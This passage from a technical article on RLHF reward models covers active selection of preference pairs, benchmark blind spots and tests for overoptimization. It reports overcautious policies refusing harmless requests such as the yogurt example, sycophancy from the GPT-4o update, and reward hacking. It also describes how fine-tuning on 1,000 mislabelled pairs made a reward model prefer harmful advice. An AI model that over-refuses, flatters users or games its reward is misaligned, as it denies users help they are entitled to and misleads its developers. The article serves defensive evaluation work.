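Zhu and colleagues suggest a simple rule based on their covariance matrix $\Sigma_D$. From the available candidates, label the pair whose feature difference $z$ has the highest value of

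$$\sqrt{z^\top(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}z}.$$

This factor also limits the reward model's error on a new pair, so the rule selects pairs for labeling where that error could be largest.

Return to the two features used earlier, one for containing a poison recipe and one for being polite. Suppose the data have 99 comparisons that differ only in politeness and one that differs only in the recipe. Ignoring $\lambda$, the rule gives these scores:

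| Candidate pair | Feature difference | Score | Score after first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal and blunt refusal | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Blunt recipe and blunt refusal | (1, 0) | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| Blunt recipe and polite refusal | (1, −1) | 10.05 | 7.1 |
| Polite recipe and blunt refusal | (1, 1) | 10.05 | 7.3 |

The rule ranks two pairs equally at the top. If the developer labels the blunt recipe against the polite refusal first, the rule then picks the polite recipe against the blunt refusal, which reverses the difference in tone. Together, the two comparisons keep the reward model from confusing harm with rudeness. After 24 such choices, the standard error of the recipe weight falls to about a fifth of its original value. If only 1% of the available pairs involved a recipe and a refusal, the developer would have to label about 2,400 random pairs to get 24 of these comparisons.

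The scores depend only on features, so if the features are fixed, a developer could choose the whole batch before anyone labels it. However, the scores don't account for how one-sided a comparison is likely to be. A pair containing a refusal and a working bomb procedure scores as high as any other pair with an equally unfamiliar difference, even though its label is nearly certain.

### Uncertain size or uncertain order?

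Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a label is most useful when the better response is still in doubt. For each pair in a fixed pool, they calculate the estimated reward gap and a margin of error. Their greedy rule labels the pair for which

$$\text{margin of error}-|\text{estimated gap}|$$

is largest. If this number is negative, the order of the two responses is already clear.

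Suppose there are 100 unrelated features, each with its own pair, and the true gap is 1 for 99 of the pairs and 0.1 for the last. Measuring every gap equally well takes a number of labels proportional to $100/0.1^2$, or 10,000. The greedy rule soon settles the easy pairs and then mostly labels the hard one, so it needs a number proportional to $100+1/0.1^2$, or 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

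Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm whose label requirement adapts to the difficulty of the pool. The main term in its guarantee is

$$\rho^*=\min_{\text{allocation}}\ \max_z\ \frac{\text{variance of the estimated gap for } z}{(\text{true gap for } z)^2},$$

where the allocation is how the algorithm divides its labels among the pairs. A pool with only clear preferences is cheap to learn from, and near-ties make it expensive. Zhao and Jun prove that, up to logarithms, this term is within a constant factor of the best any algorithm could achieve. The constant is about 1.2 if no gap is larger than 2 points but about 2,750 if gaps can reach 10. The guarantee is therefore much looser for pools that include glaring harms.

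For harmful behavior, ordering every pair correctly may not be enough, because a rule with that aim can neglect uncertainty about the size of the reward gap. Suppose a refusal's estimated lead over bomb-making instructions is 10 points with a margin of error of 6, while two refusals differ by an estimated 0.2 points with a margin of 0.5. The greedy rule gives these pairs scores of −4 and 0.3, so it picks the two refusals. But the refusal's true lead over the instructions could be anywhere from 4 to 16 points. At $\beta=1$, the odds of a harmful answer differ by a factor of about 160,000 between those extremes.

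Both rules are limited by the accuracy of their error estimates, and a reward model can give an unfamiliar response the wrong score with low estimated uncertainty. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, estimate uncertainty from the last layer alone. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track it for a small set of combined parameters in simulated control tasks. Both methods estimate uncertainty with less computation, but the estimates can still be misleading. Cercola and colleagues note that in the original 2017 work on RLHF, choosing the queries on which an ensemble disagreed most made performance worse in some tasks.

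### Does active selection beat random choice?

Two recent studies of active selection seem to reach opposite conclusions. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) generated answers to each prompt with 30 open-weight models from 12 families. An ensemble estimated the quality of each answer, a selection rule picked two answers, and a language model judged which was better. The study then used the resulting datasets to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a policy with DPO. The table shows improvements over the starting model in percentage points.

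| Selection rule | Policy benchmarks, average | Reward model accuracy, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One likely best, one likely worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 2 points as noise. By that standard, choosing pairs by uncertainty alone did no better than random choice for reward models, and it did worse for policies. Rules that selected for a large difference in quality did best. With them, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better policies than 60,000 random ones. Reward models benefited less, needing about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection. The researchers suggest that variety matters more for reward models, which would explain why random pairs worked fairly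 well.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested active selection within online DPO, where every candidate response comes from the current policy. Their method first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implied reward. They tried it on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, using models of up to 7 billion parameters and several different judges. It had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

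The exception was Gemma-2B, a small model, on the harmlessness task. With random pairs, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another, while active selection kept it almost unchanged. These drops are averages over the random runs, only some of which collapsed. Active selection seems to have prevented the collapses, but it didn't meaningfully improve the win rate.

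Differences between the candidate pools could explain much of the disagreement. Both studies tried rules that favor large gaps, but 30 different models produce a much wider range of answers than one policy does. Suppose the quality of 30 answers follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Two random answers differ by about 1.1 points on average, while the best and worst differ by about 4.1. If a single policy gives four answers with a standard deviation of 0.2, those average gaps shrink to 0.23 and 0.41, so a selection rule can widen the gap only slightly. Oh and colleagues similarly suggest that responses from the current policy are already informative enough for random choice to do well. They tested only one selection rule, so another might have worked better.

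Choosing pairs with wide quality gaps also seems to conflict with Zhao and Jun's preference for near-ties. But their theory assumes that labels follow the preference model exactly and that the goal is to order every pair in the pool. Real judges are inconsistent about close pairs, and a benchmark may mostly test clearer differences. For bad behavior, pairs with wide gaps are also more likely to set a harmful response against an acceptable one, though this depends on what the judge counts as quality. The judge in the study by Melikidze and colleagues scored truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, but not harmlessness, so it could have rated a complete bomb-making procedure above a refusal.

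### Rare harms in the candidate pool

Average scores could hide a large benefit for rare harms. If 1% of a benchmark's comparisons involve one harm, and active selection raises the reward model's accuracy on them from 50% to 90%, the overall score rises by only 0.4 points, well within the noise in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments. A similar loss would be just as hard to detect, so an unchanged average is little evidence of whether active selection helps or hurts on rare behavior.

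Choosing which pairs to label can help most where random samples are least informative, provided that the selection rule ranks mixed pairs highly. Suppose a pool of a million candidate pairs includes 1,000 mixed ones, and the developer can label only 10,000 pairs. A random sample would include about 10 of the mixed pairs, while a rule that ranked 90% of them among its top 10,000 would find 900. Oh and colleagues' rule might miss them. If a policy almost always refuses a dangerous request in nearly the same words, the rule would tend to skip that prompt because the responses hardly vary, even if one reply in 10,000 gave the instructions.

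No rule can select a response that isn't in the pool, and a pool of 100,000 replies will probably miss a one-in-a-million behavior. Adding more models helps only if at least one of them misbehaves in the relevant way. Zhao and Jun's guarantee of correct ordering also applies only to pairs in the pool. To cover a behavior that the current policy hides or has stopped showing, the developer first has to add examples of it to the pool, using earlier checkpoints, red-team attacks, less restrained models or a search against the reward model. Active selection can then reduce how many of those examples people have to label.

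## How can a developer tell whether coverage is too thin?

New comparisons are expensive, so a developer first needs to know whether the existing ones are enough. Developers usually test a reward model by holding out some comparisons, training on the rest, and measuring how often the model ranks the held-out pairs correctly. But both sets come from the same source, so a kind of response that is missing from the training set is probably missing from the held-out set too.

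*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example with three possible responses to one prompt:

| Response | Share of samples | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Suppose a reward model correctly ranks response A above B but gives the highest score to C, the worst response. If a developer samples pairs of different responses, about 92% of them compare A with B, so held-out accuracy is about 92%. Yet best-of-100 sampling would return C 87% of the time. If the developer samples pairs from that optimized policy instead, nearly all pairs of different responses compare A with C, so the reward model's accuracy is close to zero.

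In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted reward model does well on its training data and badly on held-out data. In overoptimization, scores keep improving even on held-out data while users become less satisfied. Held-out accuracy can therefore detect overfitting but miss overoptimization. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies.

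### What a benchmark can predict

A public benchmark at least uses responses from outside the developer's own dataset. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains, about 70% of them previously unreleased and from real users. In most domains, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the good one highest, so guessing would give 25%.

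The safety part has 450 prompts, each with one response that declines the request and three that comply. It therefore tests the mixed comparisons that matter most for harmful requests. But a reward model that overrates every refusal could also do well on it.

Malik and colleagues checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. Across 113 reward models, the average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling on seven other tests. Those tests covered skills such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and none measured harmful replies.

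The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. In training runs with 17 reward models, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families or versions, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts than the policy. The prompt mismatch looks like a coverage problem, and developers can't detect it from a benchmark score, which doesn't depend on the policy they plan to train. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a top reward model's training recipe instead of using the finished model.

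### Where matched pairs expose failures

A more targeted test pairs a good response with a copy that has one specific fault. Liu and colleagues built REWARDHACKBENCH (2026) this way. It has 1,203 pairs covering 13 patterns in five groups: fake or unsupported authority, broken reasoning, sycophancy, off-topic answers, and polished writing that hides errors.

Of these pairs, 784 are about law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, a language model rewrote each good answer to introduce one fault, and three law students reviewed the results. The faulty answers are on average only 1% longer than the good ones, so judging by length does little to help a reward model tell them apart. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark.

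The researchers tested eight reward models on 967 of the pairs. The table lists each model's average accuracy and its accuracy on its worst pattern. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Average | Worst pattern | Group of worst pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3, 0.6B | 67.5% | 33.9% | Fake authority |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 70.0% | 45.7% | Off-topic |
| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3B | 74.2% | 21.4% | Sycophancy |
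| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, 3B | 82.8% | 65.7% | Fake authority |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 71.0% | 43.5% | Polished errors |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3, 8B | 71.8% | 40.0% | Sycophancy |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1, 8B | 84.1% | 60.9% | Fake authority |
| InternLM2, 20B | 79.9% | 61.4% | Broken reasoning |

Five of the eight models did worse than chance on at least one pattern, and larger models weren't reliably better. The lowest result, 21.4%, was on "hedge stripping", which removes appropriate caveats from an answer. No model exceeded 78% on this pattern, which resembles the earlier medical answer that omitted a caveat.

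These failures don't show up in the averages, so a developer should look at each pattern separately. But each professional pattern has only about 60 to 70 test pairs, so at 60% accuracy the standard error is about 6 points. A score of 21.4% is clearly bad, but a difference of 5 points between two models may be noise. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that no set of patterns can include every failure. Because people and a language model wrote these faults on purpose, the pairs may not resemble what an optimized policy would write.

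### A thousand wrong labels

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* shows the same lesson about averages more starkly. Puri and Prakash were studying emergent misalignment, in which harmful training on a narrow topic causes harmful behavior on others. They made a leading reward model prefer harm, then tested it on RewardBench 2. They mainly studied an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 and trained by its developers on 26 million curated comparisons.

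They fine-tuned it on 1,000 comparisons about either medical or financial advice. Each paired a sound answer with a plausible but harmful one that was labeled as better. In one example, a two-year-old has had a first seizure with a fever. The sound answer is that a doctor must see her that day, and the harmful one is that there is usually no need to hurry to the emergency department.

A different language model wrote the 799 test pairs, so the reward model couldn't succeed just by recognizing the style of the model that wrote the training data. The pairs covered eight domains, including the two used in training. As a control, the researchers trained another copy of the reward model on 1,000 medical comparisons in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labeled better.

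| | Original | Politeness control | Medical | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers harmful advice | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Prefers harm on open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| Average lead of sound over harmful advice, in points | 37.1 | 3.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| RewardBench 2, overall | 83.8% | — | 78.5% | 79.0% |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 96.3% | — | 85.3% | 89.8% |

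On the seven domains outside the training data, the altered models preferred the harmful answer in 86.0% and 97.3% of pairs. The effect was weaker on 800 other pairs built from eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. A second Skywork reward model, based on Qwen3, gave similar results, with 91.5% and 95.7% on the advice pairs.

Despite this reversal, overall RewardBench 2 scores fell by only about 5 points, and both altered models stayed above the unaltered Qwen3 model's 77.9%. The safety scores were a clearer warning, since the medical model's safety errors rose from 3.7% to 14.7%. Still, a developer with no earlier result for comparison could consider 85.3% acceptable. The safety section mostly tests whether to decline a request, while the harmful training involved bad advice on ordinary requests. A benchmark also needs coverage, and RewardBench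 2 seems to include little of this kind of harm. Similarly, in Shi and colleagues' label-reversal experiment, a small reward model lost much of its safety accuracy while its chat accuracy stayed near 90%.

The control learned only a harmless preference for politeness, but its average lead of sound advice over harmful advice fell from 37 points to 3. At $\beta=1$, a 3-point lead reduces the odds of the harmful answer relative to the sound one by a factor of only about 20. Part of the drop is a change of scale, because fine-tuning also reduced the spread of scores on RewardBench 2 by a factor of three to six. But the lead shrank by a factor of 12, so rescaling the scores wouldn't fully restore it. Accuracy can miss this loss because it doesn't measure the size of a lead.

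The researchers traced these changes to the angle between each answer's internal representation and the direction that the last layer rewards. In the original model, sound answers were about 15 degrees closer to that direction than harmful ones. The control reduced the difference to 1.2 degrees, while harmful training left harmful answers closer by 1.0 to 1.4 degrees. After ten of the 63 training steps on harmful comparisons, the difference had shrunk by about 70%, but the model still preferred sound answers. Narrow training can evidently bring a reward model close to reversal before its rankings change much.

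All of this is evidence about wrong labels, and it doesn't show what happens when harmful examples are left out. Outside the control, every training pair contained a harmful answer, so a developer who only counted harmful responses would have found excellent coverage. The control comes closest to testing missing examples because its training pairs contained no harmful answers, but it started from a reward model that had already learned about harm. Its politer answers were also longer, less specific and more hedged. The harmful test answers tended to be hedged and reassuring too, which may explain some of the 9.5%. That figure rose to 19.4% when the model was fully fine-tuned instead of training only a smaller set of added parameters.

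Nearly every result comes from one run with 1,000 comparisons, and both reward models come from the same company. Puri and Prakash also didn't train a policy on an altered reward model, so the damage to a policy is only a plausible inference.

### Testing the responses that optimization finds

None of the tests so far use responses from the policy that the developer is training. The most direct way to include them is to optimize a policy, sample its responses, and compare the reward model's rankings with fresh labels. As the three-response example shows, the reward model's accuracy can be very different on these samples. But some drop in accuracy is normal, because one policy's responses are often similar and hard to rank. Comparing the trained policy's responses with the reference policy's responses to the same prompts makes the test clearer, and also catches a fault that now appears in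 every response from the trained policy.

A developer can do some of this checking with few extra resources by training a second reward model. Lambert describes an experiment at Anthropic that split the preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one, and scored it with both. A growing difference between the scores indicates overoptimization. But, as with an ensemble, both models may make the same mistakes because the two halves have the same gaps.

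A reward model with different training data is a better check. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), some policies trained mainly for harmlessness refused to explain the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a held-out one penalized them. The problem didn't appear on harmful prompts, where refusing was correct, so the test needs harmless prompts too.

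Fresh human labels are most useful on the highest-scoring responses. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why in a simplified model with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Optimization weights each response in proportion to $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is the response's score rank among the reference policy's responses, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. At $\beta=0.05$, the top 5% of responses get 63% of the total weight, and the bottom half gets less than 0.005%. Errors on many low-scoring bad responses therefore have little effect on the policy, but a few errors among the highest-scoring responses can ruin it.

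Good average performance doesn't rule out such mistakes. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) collected 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. For example, correct answers might have an average score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect ones have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. If both kinds are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, the reward model would score the correct answer higher in 91% of pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. But 88% of the answers that score above 7 would be wrong. Only about one answer in 7,600 would score that high, so a random test set would probably contain very few.

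In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) audit a reward signal by ranking many responses to each prompt by score, determining which are correct, and checking whether quality declines among the highest-scoring ones. The more the developer will optimize, the closer to the top the audit needs to look. Best-of-10 sampling picks a response from the top 0.1% about 1% of the time, while best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time. Gui and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that quality will keep rising beyond the number of responses tested.

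On real tasks with checkable answers, they found few failures, all in code generation. Their measure of quality near the top was about as good as ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where limiting $N$ would help, so the audit may add little for modest best-of-$N$ sampling. The tasks didn't include harmful requests, and each prompt had only 32 responses, so these results provide little evidence about heavier optimization or rare harms.

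### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 passed several tests before release. According to OpenAI, offline evaluations, including those of behavior, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong.

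None of the tests OpenAI required for release specifically tracked sycophancy. The evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. Internal hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy either, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style.

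Thin coverage better explains why testing failed than why training failed. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. If so, the main signal already penalized sycophancy to some extent. Users may well have rated many flattering replies favorably, in which case more ratings of the same kind would have reinforced the mistake. Lambert guesses that reinforcement learning favored whichever reward was easiest to increase. OpenAI doesn't describe the comparisons behind its main reward, so outsiders can't rule out a coverage gap there as well.

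The A/B tests also relied on user ratings and preferences, so a flattering model could do well on both the tests and the new reward. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behavior problems even when A/B results look good.

### A check a developer could run

The following procedure combines these tests. No study has evaluated it as a whole.

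1. List the bad behaviors that matter and, for each, count the comparisons that pair it with an acceptable response. Have careful labelers recheck a sample. This finds obvious gaps and some wrong labels, but it misses behaviors that nobody thought to list, and a count can't determine whether the reward model has learned the right feature.

2. Build about 100 matched pairs for each behavior, with the same length and tone on both sides, and look at the worst result as well as the average. Record the score gaps, and repeat the test after any later fine-tuning. Even a perfect result on 100 pairs is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%, and pairs written by hand may miss the optimizer's own exploits.

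3. Train a trial policy somewhat further than the planned policy, using a smaller KL penalty or a longer run, and save checkpoints. Sample replies to ordinary prompts, dangerous prompts, and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Best-of-$n$ sampling is cheaper but a weak substitute, since Lambert notes that reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL divergence in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. A different random seed might also lead the policy to a different exploit.

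4. Score every checkpoint with a second reward model that has different training data and, if possible, a different base model. Investigate if its scores fall while the original scores rise. This misses any mistake that both models make.

5. Give labelers the highest-scoring replies from each checkpoint, mixed with random replies and replies from the reference policy, and hide the scores and sources. Use experts where a fault is hard to see. If 300 of the highest-scoring replies to dangerous prompts include no harmful ones, the rate among such replies is probably below 1%, but it could still be one in 1,000. Labelers should also read batches from the same policy, to catch repetitive habits like the earlier "Okay" openings.

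6. When a failure appears, find its cause before buying more data. If labelers in the original dataset preferred the faulty behavior, change the instructions or the labelers. If the behavior was rare or missing, add correctly labeled mixed comparisons to the full dataset, retrain the reward model from scratch, and repeat the trial run. If the new reward model still overrates fresh examples of the same fault, it may be unable to represent the difference. If that fault disappears, thin coverage was probably the cause, but the next policy may find another one, so the developer has to repeat steps 3 to 5 with the new reward model.
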